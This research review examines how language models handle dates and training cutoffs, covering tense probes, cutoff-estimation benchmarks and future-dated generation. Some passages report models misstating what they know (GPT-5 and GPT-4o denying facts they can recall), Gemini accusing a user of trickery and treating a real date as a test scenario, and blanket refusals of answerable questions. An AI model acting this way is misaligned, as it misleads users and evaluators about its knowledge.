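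Post-trained models can persistently get the current date wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two complaints from autumn 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote that a model would not accept that it was 2025 and accused him of tricking it. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked Google's Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024, and it answered that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

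### What happens inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the parts of the 7B model that produce each answer. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer, and the researchers searched for a single direction in those numbers that determines the tense. They ran pairs of prompts such as "In 1985, there" and "In 2040, there", copied the value along that direction from one run into the other, and checked whether the verb changed to match.

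They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. A random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, the share in which both prompts call for the same tense anyway. Values copied from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there", gave the expected tense at most 46% of the time. Values from numbers in sums, such as 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741", did so more than 90% of the time in five early layers, but less often in later ones. The early layers apparently treat any year-like number as a year, and later layers take the context into account.

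This resembles how models recall facts, with the year in place of a person or country and the tense in place of an attribute. On that account, the model has learned that 2018 goes with "was", much as it has learned that France goes with Paris, and it chooses the tense without comparing 2018 with a stored value for "now". A prompt would then have no single internal date to overwrite.

To study the direct answers, the researchers asked for the date or year in four ways and disabled parts of the network at one token and five layers at a time. The most influential tokens changed with the wording. Often the most influential was the first token in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. The researchers conclude that the model has no consistent mechanism for answering directly, and that its direct answers and its choice of tense do not share a mechanism.

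The two analyses are not quite comparable. The tense prompt always has the same few words, while the direct prompts differ in length and form, so some variation is expected. The researchers also tracked only the token "202", which all years from 2020 to 2029 share, and did not search for a single direction behind the direct answers. The attempts to move the year are better evidence that the year implied by tense and the year given in direct answers are separate.

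### Attempts to move the year

All these attempts used post-trained models, mostly versions of OLMo 2 1B that van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned. The 351 target years ran from 1900 to 2250. Each table cell shows the stated year before the slash and the year implied by the tense after it.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the tense |
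|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
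| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The simplest method is a system prompt that reads "The current year is [target year]". The researchers first fine-tuned the model with a system prompt giving the year as 2023, so that it had practice with such prompts. Its direct answers then matched the target year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, with an average error of 0.45 years, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only six cases (1.7%). For a version without this practice, the figures were 50.7% for direct answers and 1.4% for verb tenses.

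The year implied by the tense stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target, so at most twelve of the 351 targets could have matched. The 1.7% match rate is therefore very weak evidence about targets a few years ahead, where some shift in the implied year seems possible.

Results vary widely among larger models. The researchers tried the same system prompt, without extra training, on nine post-trained models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. Depending on the model, the stated year was right for 23% to 100% of targets and the tense for 0.3% to 53.3%. Qwen 3.5 4B, 9B and 27B all stated every target correctly, but the tense matched in about 1% of cases or fewer for the 4B and 9B models and in 187 of 351 cases for the 27B model. In Gemma 3 4B, the tense was right more often than the stated year, for 39.9% of targets compared with 23.1%. Prompting can therefore change the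 tense in some models, but not reliably, and size alone does not predict the result.

The second method was fine-tuning on instruction data with shifted years. This moves the year a model states, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target exactly in only one of eight models. For targets in the past, the implied year stayed at 2020. For targets of 2041 and 2058, it moved forward to 2040 and 2050, but for 2223 it was only 2022. Moving the implied year forward is probably easier to teach because it means using the past tense for years that the corpus rarely mentions, whereas moving it back to 1988 would mean writing "In 2005 there will be", contrary to a great deal of pretraining text.

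A model whose associative year matches the target may still use the wrong tense for many other years, because the associative year marks only the first year where the future tense becomes more likely than the past. The researchers also scored the tense for every year from 1900 to 2250 against an ideal model, which would use the past tense for all years before the target and the future tense from then on. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave both tenses even odds for every year would score 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. With the system prompt set to 2029, the model matches the target year exactly but scores 0.91. The fine-tuned models for 2029, 2041 and 2058 score 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52.

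The third method, weight editing, changes a small part of the network directly. An edit aimed at "The current year is" moved the stated year to the target in all eight cases and left the year implied by verb tenses between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the link between years and tenses moved the implied year to within six years of every target, with scores between 0.00 and 0.10, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. This is the clearest sign that the stated and implied years are separate, at least in a small post-trained model.

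### A later date at the top of the page

For a base model with a 2023 cutoff, "In 2035 there" most naturally continues with "will". That verb implies a writer living before 2035 and makes the sentence a forecast. If nothing else in the prompt indicates the date, the model's choice of tense therefore makes a speculative continuation more likely.

A newspaper header gives 2035 as the time of writing instead of mentioning it inside the sentence. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this on base models, but they do point out that the correct tense depends on the surrounding sentence. After "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", the right verb is "were", because the speakers are looking back from 2030. A header might shift the standpoint of a whole page in the same way. The system prompts are the closest test of this, but they were given to post-trained models, and a system prompt is an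 instruction to an assistant, not the top of a document.

A researcher could test directly whether a date header changes the year from which a base model writes. They could give the model a news page dated 2035, followed by the words "In 2030 there", and compare the next verb with the one it writes under a 2023 header. If the model switched to "was" or "were" under the 2035 header, the header would have moved its implied present past 2030. That result would rule out the model treating the page as an ordinary forecast, but not as a novel set in 2035.

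Some evidence shows that a written date affects which facts a base model gives. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) covers four base models and 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a position. Sometimes a model favored the earlier holder even though it had also learned the later one. Adding a date in front of the prompt brought out the later holder in 61% to 81% of those cases. This result applies only where the researchers already knew that the model had both facts.

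The position of the date in the prompt also matters, at least in post-trained models. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used a July 2025 reform that cut Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34. Of 67 models, 20 showed knowledge of the reform, but 14 of those gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100%. Most models gave more outdated answers when the same date was in the system prompt instead. This comparison was added after the main study and used single runs on 80 addresses.

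The date in those questions was later than September 2026, so it was probably past the cutoff of every model in the study. The date made the models use the newest facts they had, which were still correct because the provinces had not changed again. If the provinces had changed again, the same behavior would have been recycling.

Fine-tuning can also tie a model's facts to a year, and *Set the Clock* (2024) reports a 2.8-fold gain in question answering when the target year was 2010. In all these cases the right answer is already in the model's training data, and the date helps to pick it out. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how this selection works in four open models. One is post-trained, and the others, judging by their names, are base models. The prompts had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for",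 with years from 2010 to 2020.

The year influenced the answer in two ways. First, the model combined the year with the player's name, so its internal representation of Ronaldo already favored the club of that year. Second, information about the year passed directly to the last word of the prompt, and later layers turned it into a preference for the right club. The two effects were roughly additive. The first works only if the year comes before the name, because the model processes text from left to right. A year in a header at the top of a page always meets this condition. But in both cases the model is choosing among clubs it has already learned. It has learned none for 2035, so it has to use the last club it knows or make one up.

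## How well models know where their training data ends

A model's "cutoff" can mean three different dates. The developer states one, tests reveal the effective cutoff, and the self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked.

The training cutoff a developer states, the cutoff estimated by testing and the cutoff the model itself gives can be years apart. OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight, post-trained model. *LLMLagBench* tested the model and estimated that its reliable knowledge ends in September 2023. When asked directly, the model answered September 2021.

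### Scoring successive versions of the same page

Cheng and colleagues estimate effective cutoffs from perplexity, without needing to see the training data. For Wikipedia, the method has five steps:

1. Take the 5,000 most edited pages and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that became a redirect for a few weeks.
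4. Rescale the monthly averages p(m) so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1: r(m) = (p(m) − min p) / (max p − min p).
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Versions of a page share most of their text, so differences in perplexity come mainly from the edits. If the training data contains the March 2020 version of the article on Liverpool, the model should predict that version better than the ones from 2017 or 2022.

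The lowest point shows which version is best represented in the training data, which may be older than the latest version the data contains. If the data held ten copies of the 2019 page and one of the 2023 page, a model would probably predict the 2019 page best. The rescaling also hides the size of the effect, because it makes a curve that barely moves look as steep as one that falls sharply. Many curves have a broad low stretch, so Cheng and colleagues treat the effective cutoff as a spread of dates.

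The table shows their results for several base models.

| Base model | Wikipedia copy the developers included | Version the model predicts best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | A few months before RedPajama's |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| Falcon-RW | None | About January 2020 |

Model size did not affect the date. Small Pythia and LLaMA models had noisier curves than large ones, but the low point fell in the same month. The three newer models retested with fewer pages gave consistent dates as long as there were more than 50 pages.

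News articles rarely change after publication, so the researchers instead compared different New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, perplexity rose on articles from early 2020, when the Pile's last web crawl ended. The method therefore finds a date close to the real end of the data for newspapers, but for Wikipedia it finds the most heavily represented period.

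### Why the best-predicted version is often old

One cause is imperfect deduplication. The developers of the C4 corpus kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once, but Cheng and colleagues still found two near-identical copies of a page in it. RedPajama's web data contained exact duplicates, even though its developers had deduplicated it by paragraph.

Pythia allows a controlled comparison because it includes models trained on the standard Pile and models trained on a deduplicated version. The Pile's developers deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The low point is sharp and falls at March 2020 for the standard models, but is blunter and earlier for the deduplicated ones. Deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the newest version but left many stray older copies from the web.

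The other cause is old text in new crawls. To measure it, the researchers indexed nearly four trillion tokens from several training corpora. For each Wikipedia topic, they retrieved the ten most similar documents, kept those that differed from some version of the page by less than 20% of their characters, and dated each one to the month of the version it matched most closely. A crawl from 2023 contained many page versions going back to 2016. In RedPajama's data, the matching copies are most common around mid-2019, and the model's perplexity is also lowest on versions from that time.

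The other models' effective cutoffs fit this explanation. LLaMA's crawls run from 2017 to 2020, RedPajama's run from 2019 to 2023, and OLMo's data includes all 20 crawls from a period similar to RedPajama's. The effective cutoffs fall in that order, with OLMo's the latest. This part of the evidence is correlational, but the mechanism is simple. A copy of an article posted to another website in 2019 can appear in every later crawl, while the 2023 version can appear only in the last ones.

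### The default year of a model's facts

The mix of old and new text also affects which facts a model gives when the prompt doesn't mention a year. *Set the Clock* tests this with 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. A typical question would ask who holds a title or an office. The paper scores each model answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the correct answer for each year.

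The pretraining data of LLaMA 2 ends in September 2022, but the 70-billion-parameter base model scored highest against the answers for 2019. It was given five example questions to show the answer format. It scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, 19.8 against those for 2021, and 55.9 when an answer that was correct in any year counted. Most of the answers that were correct for some year were therefore wrong for 2022.

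The researchers then tried to make the model default to 2022 answers. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and including examples with correct 2022 answers raised the 2022 score to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers raised it to 27.9 without a year in the prompt. Both changes left the any-year score almost unchanged, at 54.1 and 55.4. The model gained hardly any new facts and mostly switched between facts it already had.

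LLaMA 2 was also easier to move to 2019 than to any other year. The researchers suggest that pretraining data contains too little text about the most recent years, which is consistent with the surplus of old copies that Cheng and colleagues found. LLaMA 2's training data is not public, so nobody has checked whether this is true of it.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift a model's default year. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on Natural Questions, a general question set not designed to teach models about time, its answers moved towards 2017. They suspect that much of the information in the set dates from about then. A post-trained model's default year may therefore depend on its instruction data as well as its pretraining.

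### Locating the boundary with news questions

Perplexity tests need a model's probabilities, which most commercial developers do not provide. *LLMLagBench* uses only the model's answers to questions. Its developers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They read the questions and kept 1,713 whose answers they considered too unpredictable to guess before the event. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

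The prompt tells the model under test to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference. On 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers put the grades in date order and run an algorithm called PELT, which splits the series into segments to minimize the variation within them plus a penalty for each extra boundary. A sharp drop in the average grade produces a boundary, but a few lucky guesses after it do not. One model with known late training data earned full marks on only 20 of 252 questions from after its cutoff, and PELT still put the boundary in the right place.

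| Post-trained model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

Grok 4 is the clearest case. Its average grade stayed near 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, when its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Its stated and measured cutoff dates agree, but its self-reported date is about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B performed poorly throughout, averaging 0.72 before its measured cutoff and 0.19 after it, so that date is less certain.

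The benchmark's developers found a stated cutoff for 23 models. When asked for their cutoff, 17 of these models gave an earlier date, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The developers mention cautious instruction tuning as a possible reason in the case of GPT-OSS-120B. Another possibility is that the model is repeating September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which was the model behind the first ChatGPT. The web contains a great many ChatGPT answers that mention that date.

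The double boundaries are harder to interpret, because they may not mark separate stages of training. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 went through one round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and later received more selective updates. However, at least 13 of the 35 models have a boundary in February 2023, including models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Moonshot. It's unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same month. A change in the difficulty of the benchmark's questions, or in a source that all the companies use, would explain the coincidence more easily.

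Refusals also make low grades hard to interpret, because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. A model with a low grade may lack the facts or may have learned not to give them. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025, attempting only 15 and getting all of them wrong. A version that other developers had pretrained further on newer text attempted many more.

### Reasons to distrust the stated date

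The tests above mostly place the end of the training data earlier than the developer does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* discusses the opposite error, in which a model has information from after its stated cutoff. That information would make a forecasting test worthless. One possible cause is that the stated date covers only the pretraining data. Developers often collect people's preferences between answers later, and these can contain a little newer information.

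Its main example is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a post-trained model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly named 15 November and San Francisco. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November, after the stated cutoff.

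The researchers acknowledge that this may not be leakage. In October 2023 the press was already discussing a November visit, so the model could have guessed the most likely day. Either way, the first reply did not show what the model could produce, since changing the date in the system prompt by one month turned a denial into a specific answer.

The system prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's 20 January 2025 inauguration although the model's cutoff was November 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question. It adds that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so that margin often ends near the release date.

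An early effective cutoff can't replace the release date when someone chooses the date for a future-dated prompt, because the model's knowledge becomes thin at that cutoff but continues past it.

### What models claim to know about dated facts

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know, fact by fact. They wanted to find out whether researchers who test financial forecasting on past data can rely on a model's own account of its knowledge. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions.

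In the simplest task, the model must pick the correct value, usually from four options. In another, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model does not know it and is guessing, so a single choice gives both an answer and a claim about whether the model knows it.

Some facts are easy to guess. For example, this month's interest rate is often the same as last month's. The researchers therefore left out the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous value, which left 1,340 facts. For Federal Reserve decisions, they weighted rises, cuts and holds equally, since "unchanged" is correct in 78% of months. Guessing scores about 27% on the remaining facts. In the table, "correct" covers these 1,340 facts and "claimed" covers all 2,226.

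| Post-trained model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct where it claimed to know | Correct where it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

Every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing, and for the four larger models the difference remained when the researchers compared facts from the same period. But a denial from GPT-5 is weak evidence about whether the fact was in its training data. It denied knowing 46% of the facts from before its measured boundary, yet answered 75% of those correctly. It denied knowing all the facts from after the boundary and answered 33% correctly.

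Some of these denials may be reasonable. A person who was three-quarters sure of Intel's closing price in January 2021 might say they didn't know it. Such caution makes most sense for exact prices, and GPT-5's largest gap is on share prices, where it chose the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. A model can also choose the right option by following a trend, without recalling the value, as Qian and colleagues concede. Neither point justifies the use they tested, because a forecaster with 75% accuracy on past prices it claimed not to know would still look far better than it is.

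The researchers also added a past date to the prompt, such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023", and asked for a prediction of the June figure. With the date added, the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 63% to zero, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%. Accuracy went from 76% to 75% for GPT-5, stayed at 41% for Llama, and barely changed for DeepSeek. For most of the models, the date changed whether they presented an answer as a prediction, but not which answer they gave.

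In *Set the Clock*, by contrast, adding a year clearly changed the answers, because the questions leave the year open and "as of year 2022" helps the model choose between several facts it has learned. In FinDendro, the question already names the month, and the extra date only specifies when the speaker is supposed to be living. A news header dated 2035 would indicate both which year the text is about and when its writer is living, so neither result settles what effect it would have.

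Both question-based benchmarks include Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, and comparing their results shows how much an effective cutoff depends on the material. Qian and colleagues define the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between guessing and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

| Post-trained model | Stated and self-reported | Boundary on news questions | Boundary on financial facts |
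|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 |

Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of exact financial figures appears to end about two years before its knowledge of news. It continued to claim to know the figures until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen. These dates depend on the chosen threshold, more for some models than for others. With a different threshold, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims to know grows from one quarter to six.

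### Assistants that rejected the true date

Google's Gemini 3 accused Andrej Karpathy of tricking it about the year when he tried it a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its pretraining data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It apologized once it could look up the date, and BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

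Two other users described similar behavior first-hand. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking the model to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because of that date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologized and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

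In these three cases, the models explained a true date as a trick, as fiction and as an error. An ideal text predictor would have to weigh the same explanations against the possibility that the page is genuine and was written after its training cutoff. The resemblance is suggestive but weak evidence. All three cases are anecdotes about post-trained models, and people share such conversations because they are funny but rarely post the many in which an assistant accepts the date. Post-training could also have produced the suspicion, for instance if it included many invented test scenarios.

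### Which findings apply to base models

Cheng and colleagues found that the text a base model predicts best can be years older than its newest training text. The 2019 default in *Set the Clock* also comes from a base model, LLaMA 2, though its prompt began with example questions and was therefore less natural than a plain document. *Set the Clock* also reports low scores on recent answers for the original LLaMA and GPT-3, which also had no post-training.

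The boundaries from *LLMLagBench* and FinDendro come from post-trained models and apply only partly to base models. If a post-trained model keeps answering past its boundary but gets the answers wrong, its base model probably has the same drop in accuracy, because instruction data adds few facts about the news. When refusals rise at the boundary, as with Grok 4, the drop may come partly from post-training, and the base model might answer questions about later months that the assistant declines. Small point-in-time models, whose true cutoffs are known, could have shown how well such tests work, but those in FinDendro scored near chance before and after their cutoffs.

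Asking a model for its cutoff, or for what it knows, doesn't work with base models. Given the words "My knowledge cutoff is", a base model continues with a date that usually follows them in its training text, and that date is the cutoff of whichever chatbot the text came from. The closest thing to a base model's own estimate is the year implied by its verb tenses, which is usually within about a year of the model's actual cutoff.

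The year at which a model switches to the future tense can differ from the year its facts date from by default. The base versions of OLMo 2 switch at 2023 or 2024, yet most of their answers to "most recent" questions were already out of date by 2023. A base model that ignores a header dated 2035 may therefore write as if it were 2023 and name the 2019 champions as the current ones.

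## Text that models have written for future dates

Text that models write for a future date is the most direct evidence of how they treat such dates. Nearly all the published samples come from post-trained models. One study trained a base model further on research abstracts and had it write abstracts for a later year. Samples from unmodified base models are few and informal.

### GPT-3.5 and the date on a news article

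Hubinger and colleagues ran their future-date trials on post-trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The models tended to use "today" to mean the real present even when the prompt explicitly asked for an authentic future text.

They also gave one of the models, text-davinci-002, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic, varying only the date. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. Some of these articles mentioned nothing tied to a particular year, so the date alone must have changed the answer.

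GPT-3.5 could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, so it did not treat later dates as steadily less believable. It also missed easy clues, accepting a report of Democrats doing well in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and a report of snow in New York dated July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, and they called for more study.

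The trials show that a date can affect a post-trained model's answer, but not how often, because the researchers gave no counts of articles or samples. The reversal between 2050 and 2100 may be noise, since a model that is close to undecided can switch between yes and no after any small change to the prompt. Judging an article is also a different task from continuing it, so a model could label a 2050 article fake when asked and still continue it as ordinary news when the prompt contains only the top of the page.

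The researchers also dropped an example from an earlier version of their paper, which added a future date to the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". When prompted with the title alone, text-davinci-003 wrote that no single solution exists. After the trials with news articles, the researchers decided that the date's effect wasn't clearly real, and replaced the date with "ARC Technical Report". ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which does AI safety research. With this title, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution but was vague about what the solution was. Each example was a single first attempt at temperature zero.

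The base model davinci gave repetitive output, but it also seemed to treat the title as one that would not lead to a solution. The researchers reported results on dates only for GPT-3.5.

### Research abstracts for a later year

In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Changmao Li and Jeffrey Flanigan fine-tuned GPT-2, a base model from 2019, on 37,816 abstracts from 2003 to 2019 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They used 5,919 abstracts from 2020 to choose settings and 5,529 from 2021 to test the model. The fine-tuned model still only predicts text, but it has had a lot of extra training on one kind of document.

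The prompt contained no date. It was only the marker that separates documents, and the year came in through the vocabulary. Li and Flanigan noticed that words rise and fall in research abstracts. "Neural" became common after 2013, for example, and "pretrain" after 2018. Their simplest method uses these trends to change the probability of each word:

1. For each word w, record the logarithm of its frequency in each of the last few years.
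2. Feed these numbers to a small neural network, which outputs a bias B(w) for the coming year. A positive bias means that the word should become more common.
3. Add the bias to the score s(w) that GPT-2 gives the word at each point in the text, so that p(w) is proportional to exp(s(w) + B(w)).

The second method replaces the frequencies with a summary of how abstracts used the word in each year. It tended to bring in fashionable terms whether or not they suited the text. One abstract it generated started as an overview of information extraction and then gave multi-document summarization as its special focus. The third method adds a gate that strengthens or weakens the bias depending on the text written so far.

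For comparison, Li and Flanigan fine-tuned GPT-2 without any bias, either on all the years or on only the most recent few. The table gives the results for 2021. The second column leaves out common words such as "the", so it better measures whether the model predicts the subject matter. Each model also wrote 100 abstracts, and the last column measures how closely the words in each one match those in the most similar real abstract.

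| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity on content words | Match with real abstracts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years, no bias | 22.76 | 102.03 | 16.22 |
| Last three years, no bias | 21.06 | 92.06 | 19.01 |
| Bias from word frequency | 20.20 | 87.68 | 19.98 |
| Bias from word use | 23.21 | 102.11 | 18.20 |
| Bias from word use, with gate | 19.81 | 82.43 | 20.12 |

The gated model did best on all three measures. Leaving out the older abstracts gave about half of its improvement on content words, but this method is unreliable because it made predictions worse for 2020. Without the gate, the bias from word use did not improve perplexity over the plain model.

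Language researchers then rated abstracts from most of the models without knowing which model had written them. They found the method clear and correct in 100% of the gated model's abstracts and 42% of the plain model's. They rated the method as new in 50% and 25% respectively, the topic as new in 33% and 8%, and the problem as new in 17% for both. Anything that matched recent research counted as new, even if it was not original.

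Li and Flanigan state that they evaluated 100 abstracts per model, but the percentages for these two models and the word-frequency model are all multiples of 1/12, rounded, which would be an odd coincidence with 100 abstracts. The ratings may come from far fewer, in which case a difference between 8% and 33% could be three abstracts.

The published samples look older than 2021. The gated model's abstract describes finding relations between named entities by clustering word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The plain model's abstract describes a rule-based classifier for telling apart the senses of a word. The ungated model's abstract describes work under FP7, a European Union research programme that ended in 2013. There are too few samples to be sure, but they look more like reuse of older research than extrapolation. Shifting the vocabulary towards recent trends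 raised the scores, but these abstracts still don't read like work from 2021.

Because the date was never in the text, the study can't show how a base model responds to a date.

### News for the coming months

In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that names a future month. They used reinforcement learning to further train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Alibaba. In the first stage, the model learned to date and order events using more than 200,000 New York Times articles from 2016 to 2023. In the second, it learned to predict the month of later events using 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024, plus some artificial ones.

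Liu and colleagues used artificial articles for the test period, August 2024 to February 2025, to avoid training on real news from those months. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger post-trained model, wrote the articles from the news of May to July 2024. This precaution depends on DeepSeek-V3's training cutoff being July 2024, as they state, but the version they name is from March 2025, so its training data could include later text.

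The model then wrote news without any training on that task:

1. The prompt named a month and one of eight themes, such as business or politics, and asked for three news items.
2. A separate program converted each item into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers used these numbers to pick five varied items for each theme, or 40 for each month.
3. For each of the 40, they calculated the similarity to every real New York Times item from that month and kept the highest value. The month's score is the average of these 40 values.

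In symbols, the score is (1/40) Σ max cos(g, r), where g is a generated item, r is a real one, and cos is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers. The maximum is over all the real items from the month. The table shows the scores for five of the eight models, multiplied by 100.

| Post-trained model | Average score | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-R1 | 48.90 | 47.75 | 50.81 |
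| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.81 | 46.85 | 51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.96 | 46.21 | 50.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Time-R1's starting point) | 47.66 | 46.89 | 48.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.46 | 45.29 | 49.64 |

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that their training carries over to writing about the future. The gap between Time-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is only 0.09 points, and all eight models are within 1.8 points of each other. DeepSeek-V3's score varied by almost five points from one month to another.

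The score also doesn't distinguish extrapolation from recycling, because an item scores well if it resembles any one of the month's real articles. Reports about a summit or an interest-rate decision will nearly always resemble something, whether they describe 2025 or 2023. Comparing the generated items with real news from a different year would help. If the items generated for January 2025 matched the real news of January 2022 equally well, the month in the prompt would have made no measurable difference.

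The test of dating events has a similar weakness. The model was given the headline and summary of a real article from the test period and had to name its month. Each answer scored e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting, minus any penalties. Time-R1 scored 0.778, DeepSeek-R1 0.750 and the starting model 0.604. If the articles were spread evenly over the seven months, a program that always answered "July 2024" in the right format would score about 0.78, and one that always answered "November 2024" would score about 0.95. The training may therefore mainly have taught the model which period to name.

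### Stories set after the cutoff

Some researchers have used fiction to get forecasts from chatbots. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, compared asking ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 direct questions with asking them for stories set in the future. Both models had a stated cutoff of September 2021, and the experiment ran between April and June 2023. A later version of the paper has "Base ChatGPT" in its title, but both models are post-trained.

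One set of questions was about the March 2022 Academy Awards. The direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the presenter read out the same nominees and announce the winner. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times, for 100 answers per prompt. The table shows how often ChatGPT-4 named the real winner.

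| Award and real winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Supporting actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of this difference comes from direct answers that named nobody or several people. For best actor, almost half of the direct answers gave no prediction and 26% gave several names. Only 26% named one person, and 19 of those 26 answers named Smith. The model already favored him, and the story format made it name one person. For best actress, the story format also changed which nominee the model picked. Chastain was named in 42 of the 100 stories, but in only 13 of the 59 direct answers that named one person, which is about the rate expected from guessing among five nominees.

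There are reasons to doubt that this was forecasting. The Academy announced the nominees in February 2022, so the prompts contained information from after the cutoff, which reduced the problem to a choice among five people or ten films. The experiment also covers only five awards from one evening. Asking each question 100 times does not add independent tests, because a model that leans towards the right person will get a perfect score if it always follows that leaning.

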